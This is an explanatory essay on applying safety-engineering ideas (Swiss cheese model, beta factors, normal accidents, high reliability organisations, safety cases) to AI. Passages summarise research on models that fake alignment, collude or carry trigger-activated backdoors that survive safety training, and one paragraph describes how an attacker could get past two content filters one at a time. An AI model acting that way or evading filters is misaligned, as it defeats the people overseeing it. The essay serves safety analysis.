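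Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, as when the Chernobyl operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, unreliable alarms and procedures that nobody can follow, come from earlier decisions by designers and managers and can lie dormant for years. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes. People can swat them one by one, but more will keep coming until someone drains the swamp. He wanted doctors to ask why the defences had failed rather than who had blundered.

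In the hospital example, suppose a nurse reviews the model's ranking and also checks on everyone still waiting after two hours. If the nurse overlooks a record, that is an active failure, which affects one layer for a moment. A decision to cut the number of nurses is a latent condition that weakens both the review and the later check.

### The argument over the model

Leveson calls the Swiss cheese model another version of the domino model from the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She objects that it assumes the barriers are independent and that their holes line up partly by chance. Erik Hollnagel, another accident theorist, classes it as "complex linear" because causes combine along a line and do not act back on one another. Sidney Dekker argues that such models encourage managers to perfect each part and neglect the whole. Other critics find the Swiss cheese model too vague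 to use because investigators can't tell from it what counts as a slice or a hole.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the comparison with dominoes confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. The fall of one domino is sufficient to bring down the next, but in Reason's model the failure of one barrier does not make the next one fail. Each failure is necessary for the accident, and none is sufficient alone. Hopkins also rejects Leveson's claim that the model ignores causes laid down years earlier. He is plainly right, because the model includes such causes as latent conditions.

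Hopkins is less convincing on independence. He accepts that barriers are often not fully independent and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down all the rest, but adds that "this is not the fault of the model". Reason's theory allows for shared causes, as the cut in nursing staff shows, but the drawing does not make them obvious. In a 2005 survey by Perneger, most health professionals who were comfortable with the model knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole was a failure. Larouzee and Le Coze report that only a few realised that a hole could represent a latent condition as well as an unsafe act. Even Perneger's summary, in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing "at random".

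Reason claimed less for the model than many of its users did. In 1997, he worried that investigators had gone too far in searching for causes remote from the accident. In a 2006 review of the model, written with Hollnagel and another colleague, he conceded that no experiment could refute it and said he had never intended it as that kind of scientific model. He still considered it systemic and valued it mainly for its practical use. Larouzee and Le Coze largely agree with him. Kroll and colleagues treat it as an older model that safety science has moved beyond, because it assumes that failure is random.

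### From barriers to research areas

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, applied the idea of layered defences to extinction risks in general. Its three layers are prevention, which stops a catastrophe from starting; response, which stops it from becoming global; and resilience, which lets some people survive it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concluded that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three.

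These layers resemble Reason's because a disaster has to get past each in turn. The probability of extinction is the probability that prevention fails, times the probability that response fails once prevention has failed, times the probability that resilience fails once both have failed. Halving any of these three probabilities halves the probability of extinction. The later probabilities must take the earlier failures into account, because a war that made a catastrophe more likely could also leave governments less able to respond to it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discussed such conditions as "risk factors" that weaken the layers without threatening extinction alone.

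The following year, Hendrycks and colleagues included a Swiss cheese drawing in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. The slices represent the paper's four research areas: robustness to unusual events and attacks, monitoring of models, alignment with human values, and systemic safety, which covers wider threats such as cyberattacks. According to the caption, pursuing several avenues of research "creates multiple layers of protection". The paper cites neither Reason nor Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for his theory of accidents in complex systems.

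When the layers in the Swiss cheese model are research areas instead of barriers, there are no failure probabilities to multiply into an overall risk. A barrier stands between a hazard and a person, and an engineer can test how often it fails. A research area can produce a barrier only if researchers find a method that works and a developer installs it. Nobody can measure how often "alignment research" fails in the way a hospital can measure how often a nurse overlooks a patient.

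The four areas also do not all back one another up. In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that safety requires work on every one. A misaligned system may be unsafe in itself, an aligned system may pursue the wrong goal after an unusual event, and attackers may break into the software that runs it. In a fault tree, these failures would go under an OR gate, since any one could cause harm, whereas the slices of cheese would go under an AND gate, since all of them must fail. If each area had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of harm would be 0.01 per cent with the AND gate and 34 per cent with the OR gate.

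The layers only partly back each other up. Monitoring can back up alignment, for instance when an anomaly detector notices a model gaming its objective, but protection against hackers would not stop a misaligned model from doing harm on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues call their drawing of the layers "highly simplified". It is a reasonable argument against putting all research effort into one problem, but it can't be used to judge how safe a particular system is.

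### The beta factor

If a system has three protections that fail independently, each 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Nuclear engineers know that this figure is often far too low. Three identical pumps may all stop in the same flood, or because the same technician fitted the same part wrongly in each. A simple way to allow for this is the beta-factor method. The beta factor, β, is the share of each component's failures that come from a cause common to all of them. If each of *n* components fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

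P = βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

If three protections each fail 10 per cent of the time, and a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that defeats all three, the probability that they fail together is P = 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205. The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The total is about 2 per cent, some twenty times the 0.1 per cent expected if all failures were independent.

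| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 2.05% | 2% |

With a beta factor of 20 per cent, adding seven layers to the original three makes almost no difference. Reducing the beta factor to 1 per cent makes those three about ten times safer. Engineers therefore try to make the layers different, for example by using two kinds of pump with separate power supplies.

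AI safety writers do not appear to have used the beta factor between 2016 and 2023, although some recognised the problem it addresses. Amodei and colleagues, for example, warned that several reward functions might fail in a correlated way, but they did not try to estimate how often. A lack of data may explain this. Engineers can estimate a beta factor for pumps from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for AI alignment methods. Even a rough guess would have been useful, because it would have shown how quickly extra layers stop helping.

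Kroll and colleagues warn against the same multiplication in other industries. Organisations often calculate a risk by multiplying several small failure probabilities, some supplied by the components' own manufacturers, and then ignore the risk because the result is tiny.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. To their knowledge, nobody had studied this specific question before. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated.

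They chose seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback replaces many of those ratings with ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them.
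- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person split a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined result.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat each technique, and used published research and their own reasoning to judge whether the technique was vulnerable to them. The table below rearranges their summary.

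| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The AI learns early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
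| AIs collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in many areas | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in a dangerous way | All except Scientist AI | |

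The cheapest techniques share the most weaknesses. Every condition that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, so a developer who used all three would have three layers with many of the same holes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of text, and depend on someone being able to judge its answers.

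Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition, dangerous generalisation, clearly makes both fail. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on whether developers can add debate to current training methods. They also suggest public funding for Scientist AI, because companies are unlikely to accept a less capable product when their competitors do not.

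They draw a more general lesson, that a technique that fails in different cases from the others can be more useful than a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. In the hospital example, the ranking model and the nurse together miss 73 urgent patients a year. Suppose the hospital considers adding either a second model, which misses 5 per cent of urgent patients, or a short questionnaire, which misses half of them.

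| Added check | Misses among all urgent patients | Misses among the 73 | Undetected urgent patients per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, if independent | 5% | 5% | 4 |
| Second model, trained on the same records | 5% | 60% | 44 |
| Questionnaire | 50% | 50% | 37 |

The questionnaire is ten times worse than the similar model on its own, but slightly better as a third layer because it does not depend on the same records.

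Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. Its weaknesses include its reliance on their own judgements and a summary table that does not always match the text. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text describes it as possibly prone to both. This matters because they recommend iterated amplification partly for its small number of failure modes.

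Techniques that share a failure condition also do not necessarily have correlated failures. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to collusion, but if AIs almost never collude, this will hardly affect how often the techniques fail together. Dung and Mai do not estimate how likely each condition is or how often each technique fails when it occurs, and both are needed to calculate a joint probability of failure.

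Some of the seven could not be layers in the same system. Human feedback and representation engineering are easy to combine, but Scientist AI requires a different design, and iterated amplification assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its values in the same process. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which are the protections most like barriers in a system in operation, though they noted that such different approaches could add a great deal to a layered defence.

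### What developers rely on and what anyone has measured

By 2025, the largest developers had made defence in depth an explicit part of their plans. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists it as a core principle in the post *How we think about safety and alignment*, and that Google DeepMind's AGI safety agenda includes it as a protection against misuse. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models, argued in 2025 that interpretability is best seen as one layer among several.

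There is little measured evidence on whether such layers fail together. The clearest case Dung and Mai cite is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, which made them misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Training with human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against deliberate attacks could all fail to remove the backdoor, even in combination. A common cause therefore defeated several protections. But the researchers inserted the backdoor deliberately, so the result does not show how often these methods fail together on problems that arise by accident.

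A developer could measure this for filters that block harmful requests. Suppose it sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to each of two filters, and each lets 100 through. If the filters failed independently, about 10 requests would get past both. If 40 get past both, the beta factor is about 36 per cent, and the developer should look for what those 40 have in common.

Such a test would still underestimate the danger from a determined attacker. Even if two filters are independent and only one harmful request in 100 gets past both, a user who tries 100 unrelated wordings has a 63 per cent chance of success. A user who can tell which filter blocked a request could work on one filter at a time. If each filter lets through one attempt in ten, this would take about 20 attempts on average instead of 100, provided that the change that gets a request past the second filter does not make the first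 one block it. Neither the picture of shifting holes nor the beta factor allows for an attacker who deliberately lines up the holes. Developers can make this harder by concealing which filter refused a request and by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

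## Normal accidents and high reliability organisations

Adding safeguards to a system can make it harder to understand. During the Three Mile Island accident, conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the operators' confusion. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the accident and argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail badly however well people run them. Other researchers responded by studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions. AI safety writers borrowed from both Perrow and these researchers.

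### Perrow's two axes

Perrow's theory depends on two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see or follow at the time, for example through feedback loops. Coupling is tight if a change in one part affects the next at once, with "no slack or buffer or give" between them. Complex interactions allow small failures to combine in unexpected ways, and tight coupling lets them spread before anyone understands what is happening.

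Better operators can't solve this, in Perrow's view, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. In a complex system, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise. In a tightly coupled one, they need to follow central instructions immediately. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, give these examples, based on Perrow's own chart:

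| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear power plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, discusses two AI applications that belong in different parts of this table. High-frequency trading is complex and tightly coupled. Trading programs react to one another's trades, creating feedback loops that nobody designed, and the programs act too fast for a person to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, such a loop cut the value of US shares by a trillion dollars within minutes.

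Software that scores defendants for sentencing is much more loosely coupled, because the score takes effect only through a judge, who usually has time to question it. Its interactions in any one case are also fairly linear, since the score goes to a single person, even if nobody can explain how the model works. A court that let the software set sentences automatically would tighten the coupling without changing the model.

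### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid to find out how people ran such hazardous systems with so few accidents. In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summarised the findings as five principles. Dietterich's *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) describes how organisations put each one into practice. The last column applies the principles to the invented hospital.

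| Principle | Operational practice | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report and study near misses | Nurses report an urgent patient whom they found late, even if the patient recovered |
| Reluctance to simplify | Colleagues with different training challenge each explanation | A nurse and an engineer both review an odd ranking |
| Sensitivity to operations | A small group keeps track of the whole operation at all times | A senior nurse watches the waiting room as well as the screen |
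| Commitment to resilience | Teams practise improvising | Staff rehearse a day without the ranking |
| Deference to expertise | Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations | A receptionist can stop the queue for a patient who looks worse |

(Weick and colleagues originally called the fifth principle "under-specification of structures".)

These organisations get around Perrow's dilemma by centralising goals and culture while leaving many decisions to the people closest to the problem. Williams and Yampolskiy also describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories by considering time. If a plant has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one over 30 years is 45 per cent. If good practices reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000, the 30-year chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Perrow would still be right that an accident would eventually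 happen if the plant kept running, but the plant would almost certainly close first.

Good practices can also decay as staff gradually depart from written procedures to save time. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that high reliability theory explains how organisations resist this drift, and that Perrow's theory explains what can happen when they fail to.

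### Three proposals for AI

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wanted people and AI systems to form high reliability organisations together. The software would look for anomalies in its own behaviour, combine several different models and send each problem to the best-qualified person. It would also monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and could halt operations. Monitoring the team could backfire, because staff who know that software is assessing their attitudes may hide doubts and mistakes that the organisation needs to know about.

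Dietterich's most practical recommendation was to avoid deploying AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. At 15 public events, face recognition software used by South Wales Police correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and gave 2,451 false alarms, or about 179 alarms per event, of which about 16 were correct. Dietterich thought a police force could manage this by having people check every alarm, but that an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing someone who might be armed.

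Dietterich did not report a trial of any of this on a learning system. The closest precedent came from the US Navy. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried the autonomous defence system Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the Navy then adopted high reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers.

Maas, then a legal researcher in Copenhagen, was more pessimistic and warned regulators not to rely on keeping a person "in the loop", since that person may trust the machine out of habit or have no time to act. Maas advised regulators instead to look for ways to loosen the coupling or make the AI easier to understand, and to limit its speed or autonomy outside its intended setting. They were also advised to encourage companies to share incident reports and to use varied designs, so that systems do not all fail together.

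Maas called these suggestions "largely speculative" and did not test them. Stock exchanges already add slack by pausing trading after sudden falls, but AI safety writers did not prompt them to do so. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) later repeated much of Maas's advice, still as recommendations.

Maas overstated the case by writing that emerging AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria, since the sentencing example does not meet them all. But Maas also pointed out that people may not recognise a near miss, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to run AI as a high reliability organisation. Radar shows the distance between two aircraft that come too close, but there may be no sign that a ranking model almost put a stroke patient last, in which case nobody will file a report.

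Williams and Yampolskiy turned Perrow's axes into a rating scheme:

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

They rated the movement of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, as medium. They rated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016, as catastrophic because social networks are both complex and tightly coupled. They scored possible damage separately, and Tay's score was low. They also rated HAL-9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

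For any rating of medium or above, they recommend simplifying the system around the AI and adding central control. But they write earlier in the paper that centralisation tightens coupling. In their table, one step towards simpler interactions combined with one step towards tighter coupling never changes the rating, so the advice helps only if the gain in simplicity is larger than the increase in coupling.

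The other rules are more useful. If an AI acts quickly and people cannot easily see what it is doing, it should have a monitoring system. If switching off the AI would stop an important service, that service should have a backup that does not use AI.

Williams and Yampolskiy did not apply the guide within an organisation. They had to guess how well Microsoft's engineers could observe Tay, and they left use on real problems to future work. The Roomba example shows how much the ratings depend on the analyst's imagination. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from the robot's movement at about $200, then added a footnote about a similar robot that became so tangled in a sleeping person's hair that paramedics had to help.

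### From organisations to anomaly detectors

In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued for better anomaly detectors by citing the needs of high reliability organisations. Building them is a reasonable but difficult research problem. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day, 5 of whom have records unlike anything in the training data. A detector that finds 90 per cent of those 5 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others will raise about 24 alarms a day, of which only four or five are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary patients.

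A detector does only part of what a high reliability organisation does. A nurse who gets an accurate alarm also needs time to investigate and permission to stop the queue. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Dietterich's paper and a book chapter on the first of the five principles, preoccupation with failure, but do not discuss the other four. They also omit Dietterich's condition that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk settings without a highly reliable organisation around it, writing only that such organisations "may" run future systems. A research agenda for computer scientists can reasonably focus on software, but without that condition a developer could build the detector and ignore the organisation.

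Later writers applied the principles to software alone. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposes them for managing AI agents. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that has several models attempt the same step and adopts the consensus answer, and presents this as "deference to expertise". It is closer to the opposite, because if only one of five models notices a problem, the others outvote it, whereas one junior sailor who notices a problem on an aircraft carrier can halt operations.

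### Assessing a safety culture

Safety culture means the shared beliefs, habits and incentives that affect how people in an organisation deal with danger. For example, it influences whether a junior pilot will overrule a captain. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a culture like an operating system. They cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality.

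Industries with hazardous technology assess safety culture through anonymous surveys, which ask staff, for instance, whether they would report a mistake or whether managers act on warnings. They also use audits to compare what people do with what the procedures require, and incident reports to see which problems staff notice and how the organisation responds. As Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) describes, nuclear plants file event reports with their regulator, and aviation has reporting systems as well as audits of airlines, airports and air traffic control.

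All of these measures can mislead. Leveson describes schemes that rewarded groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reports fell, but serious accidents rose because staff hid the smaller problems and nobody fixed them. Assessors therefore need to know why a number is low, which is a good reason to combine methods. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel combined a survey of workers at all five of the company's US refineries with staff interviews and document reviews.

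By 2023, crash investigators had examined the safety culture of Uber's self-driving car unit, but only after a death. No similar assessment of a general-purpose AI developer appears to have been published. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) came closest in subject. It reported an April and May survey of experts on whether they agreed with up to 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, including some on culture. The survey did not cover what the companies' staff experienced.

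More evidence exists now, though most of it concerns written policies. The company questionnaire for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) has 16 questions on whistleblowing. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), relying largely on public information. Only five of the companies completed the questionnaire, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

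*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' culture from their published frameworks. It gives xAI 50 per cent for risk culture, partly because the company's framework mentions employee surveys. The quoted passage describes asking employees to predict progress in AI, which would reveal little about whether they feel able to report a danger. xAI scores 75 per cent for "speak-up culture" because it promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. An assessor in aviation would also want to know how many people had used the reporting system and what happened to them afterwards.

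### Leveson's objection

Leveson objects that high reliability theory confuses reliability with safety. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates the difference. She also says that most major accidents happen while a system is operating with high reliability.

Leveson also objects that researchers identify these organisations by their low accident rates, which does not show that the five principles caused those rates. She writes that organisations which followed the principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites Texas City and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In her view, the industries with the best records owe them to system safety engineering, including hazard analysis and design.

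The point about reliability is partly a dispute over what the word means. Kroll and colleagues note that high reliability organisations can sometimes stay safe with unreliable equipment because people watch for problems and manage them. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) likewise describes such organisations as treating recovery from failure as part of reliability. Allowing anyone to halt operations makes a service less dependable from hour to hour, but organisations accept this for the sake of safety.

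Texas City is also a doubtful example of an organisation that followed the principles. The independent panel found that BP had not established an open and trusting relationship between managers and workers at some of its refineries, which is hard to reconcile with a preoccupation with failure. But Williams and Yampolskiy observe that supporters of the theory can explain an accident by saying the organisation had stopped behaving like a high reliability organisation. If they always decide this after the accident, no accident can count against the theory. A fairer test would be to score many organisations on the five principles first, then compare their accident rates over the following years.

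## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. After an organisation has analysed the hazards and added safeguards, someone still has to decide whether to use the system, and the safety case sets out the reasons for that decision.

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, argument and context. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "this train can stop within 800 metres". The evidence might be test results, a hazard analysis or operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Brake tests done only on dry track, for example, prove little about stopping on wet track. The context states the conditions under which the claim holds, including the weather.

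Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) says that a safety case should last as long as the system does, so its owners have to revise it when the system or its surroundings change.

### From reactors to oil platforms

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Detailed rules suit equipment that is much the same everywhere, but early reactors varied a good deal, so it made sense to ask each operator to explain why its own plant was safe.

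The offshore oil industry also adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this a legal duty in 1992. An operator could not run an installation until the regulator had accepted its case. The new system required operators to show that they understood their own hazards, instead of relying on inspectors to find breaches of detailed rules.

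The method has since spread to railways, road vehicles and radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018). *Safety Case Development*, an older paper on industrial practice, describes safety cases becoming larger, more complex and more expensive as systems grew more complicated.

### A safety case for the hospital

Suppose the invented hospital wants to justify using its ranking model. Under its old system, about 100 urgent patients a year waited unnoticed, and managers decide the new one must do no worse. The main claim of the safety case is that no more than 100 urgent patients a year will wait unnoticed, provided the hospital sees about 1,000 patients a day and a nurse reviews every ranking.

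Three further claims support it, each with its own evidence:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model misses about 5 per cent of urgent patients | It missed 100 of 2,000 urgent patients in a test on last year's records |
| Nurses catch about 80 per cent of those misses | In a trial, nurses found 40 of 50 misses that researchers had planted among 500 records |
| The hospital will notice if either figure gets worse | Staff look up the original ranking of every patient who later returns as an emergency |

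The argument connecting them is the earlier calculation, which gave 73 undetected patients a year.

The claim about nurses is the weakest. To keep undetected patients to 100 a year or fewer, nurses have to catch at least 73 per cent of the model's 365 annual misses. They caught 80 per cent in the trial, but with a sample of only 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67 to 89 per cent. At 67 per cent, 120 patients a year would go undetected and the main claim would be false.

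A larger trial would narrow that range, but the more serious problem is that nurses may catch fewer misses in normal work than they did in the trial. One in ten trial records was a planted miss, and the nurses knew they were looking for them. On an ordinary day, about one record in 1,000 is a miss, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see. If nurses catch only 60 per cent in normal work, 146 patients go undetected. The hospital could get better evidence by adding a few fictional patients to the daily ranking without telling the nurses when.

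Writing out the case made this weakness easier to find, though it did not make the hospital safer. A report that gave only the total of 73 would have hidden it. The case still depends on someone having identified the right hazards. STPA can help with that because it ends in safety requirements, as Qi and colleagues describe, and each requirement can become a claim in the case.

### Machine learning and the York guidance

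Assurance engineers were adapting safety cases to machine learning by 2017. That year, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann used the structure of a safety case to examine neural networks that help self-driving cars see, and considered what evidence could show the networks were good enough. In 2019, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues proposed a framework of claims, arguments and evidence for autonomous systems and used it to find gaps in existing methods. Khlaaf later worked on the Codex hazard analysis.

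*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a procedure for building a safety case. It divides development into six stages, each ending with a reusable pattern of argument that developers complete with their own evidence.

| Stage | Main evidence | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
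| Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the requirements that fall to the learned component | At 50 metres from a crossing, a car's software must identify pedestrians on or near it |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness, and a check that meeting them would deliver safe operation | The software must recognise a person in any pose |
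| Data management | Requirements for the data, reasons for them, three separate data sets, a log of how developers produced them, and the results of checks | X-ray images must represent the types of machine that UK hospitals use |
| Model learning | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | Errors in bright sunlight send the team back to collect more images |
| Verification | Results of independent tests or mathematical proofs, and a log showing that developers did not see the verification data | Testers blur images to find out how much dirt on a lens the model can tolerate |
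| Deployment | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios, and a log of the errors to expect | An eye-disease system advises doctors for six months, but they can overrule it |

The stage on safety requirements deals with a problem Varshney had also raised, that average error is a poor measure of harm. Hawkins and colleagues point out that mistaking a 40 mph sign for a 30 mph sign is less dangerous than mistaking it for a 70 mph sign. Developers therefore have to set targets for the particular outputs that could contribute to a hazard.

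The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate balance with a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney problems. Men supplied 93.6 per cent of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. Completeness is harder to achieve, because 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations to cover. Developers will rarely have examples of them all, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why the system is acceptable anyway.

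These checks might have caught the error in the real healthcare model that used past costs as a proxy for medical need. Developers following the guidance must show that their labels represent what they are meant to measure, so an assessor could have asked whether spending measures illness.

The people who collect verification data try to break the model, and they keep that data from its developers, who might otherwise fix individual failures without fixing the wider weakness. Hawkins and colleagues also accept formal proof as evidence, but want it in terms that matter to the user. For example, a proof that small changes to an image's pixels will not affect the model's answer is little evidence of how the model performs in rain.

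Some of the examples are less rigorous than the procedure. In one, a pedestrian detector is 80 per cent accurate on a single image, so the car takes a majority vote over several consecutive images. With five images, the vote would be right about 94 per cent of the time if the detector's errors were independent, but consecutive images are very similar, and a detector that misses someone in a dark coat in one will probably miss the same person in the next.

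The guidance also deliberately covers only the learned component, mainly when developers train it on labelled examples before release, and assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct. Hawkins and colleagues tell users to consider whether the people overseeing a model may trust it too much, which is the weak point in the hospital's case, but they leave analysis of the wider system to other standards. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS requirements as always based on a model's performance and robustness, which is broadly right, but the guidance allows other kinds, such as interpretability, when they affect safety.

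The first version of AMLAS described a method that its creators had not yet tried in case studies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, working through the 34 pieces of documentation in the method's six stages. The system ran in a simulator, so the safety case did not have to justify putting a car on a public road, but it did cover working software rather than a hypothetical product.

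### What AI safety writers had by 2023

Assurance engineers read at least some AI safety research. Hawkins and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they warn that relying too heavily on one measure can produce unintended behaviour. Apart from MIRI's mention of a safety case paper in 2014, AI safety researchers borrowed much less from assurance engineering.

In 2018, DeepMind researchers divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, using "assurance" to mean monitoring and controlling a system while it runs. Assurance engineers use the word differently, to mean establishing justified confidence that a system is fit for use. Monitoring can contribute to that confidence, but it is not itself an argument that the system is safe enough.

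*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and many colleagues, including Khlaaf, came closer. It asked AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence and arguments, and proposed ways to check them, such as outside audits and rewards for people who find flaws. A safety case also relies on claims, evidence and arguments, but a developer could make well-supported claims about privacy, bias and security without combining them into an argument that one system is safe enough for one use.

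In 2021, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, proposed something more like a full argument, a "training story" that developers would write before training a model. Its first part, the training goal, describes how they want the model to work internally and why such a model would be safe. The second, the training rationale, explains why they expect training to produce that model rather than another that scores equally well.

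For the hospital, the goal might be a model that looks for signs of serious illness, much as a nurse does. The rationale would have to explain why training would not instead produce a model that recognises which clinic a patient came from, if the clinic happened to predict urgency in the data. A safety case built only on test results could miss the difference, because both models might pass. Training stories are therefore useful when designers do not know how a system reaches its answers, a problem that most older safety cases did not face.

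A training story resembles a safety case only up to the end of training. It does not need to specify who will use the model, how much risk is acceptable or what happens when staff are absent, and no independent reviewer has to accept it before release. Hubinger arrived at the idea of a written argument for safety without drawing on decades of engineering literature about how such arguments go wrong.

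### Safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI*. They described four kinds of argument a developer could make:

- **Inability:** the AI could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** it might be able to, but measures such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but it will behave well.
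- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Safety cases become harder to support as AI systems become more capable. Tests can show fairly directly that a weak model can't plan a cyberattack, but it is much harder to show that a highly capable model will never plan one.

Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop and to deploy. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, also began a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped produce a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The developer identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks to represent each one, and argues that the risk is low because the model does poorly on those tasks. The institute can publish templates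 and test models, but it can't require a company to submit a case.

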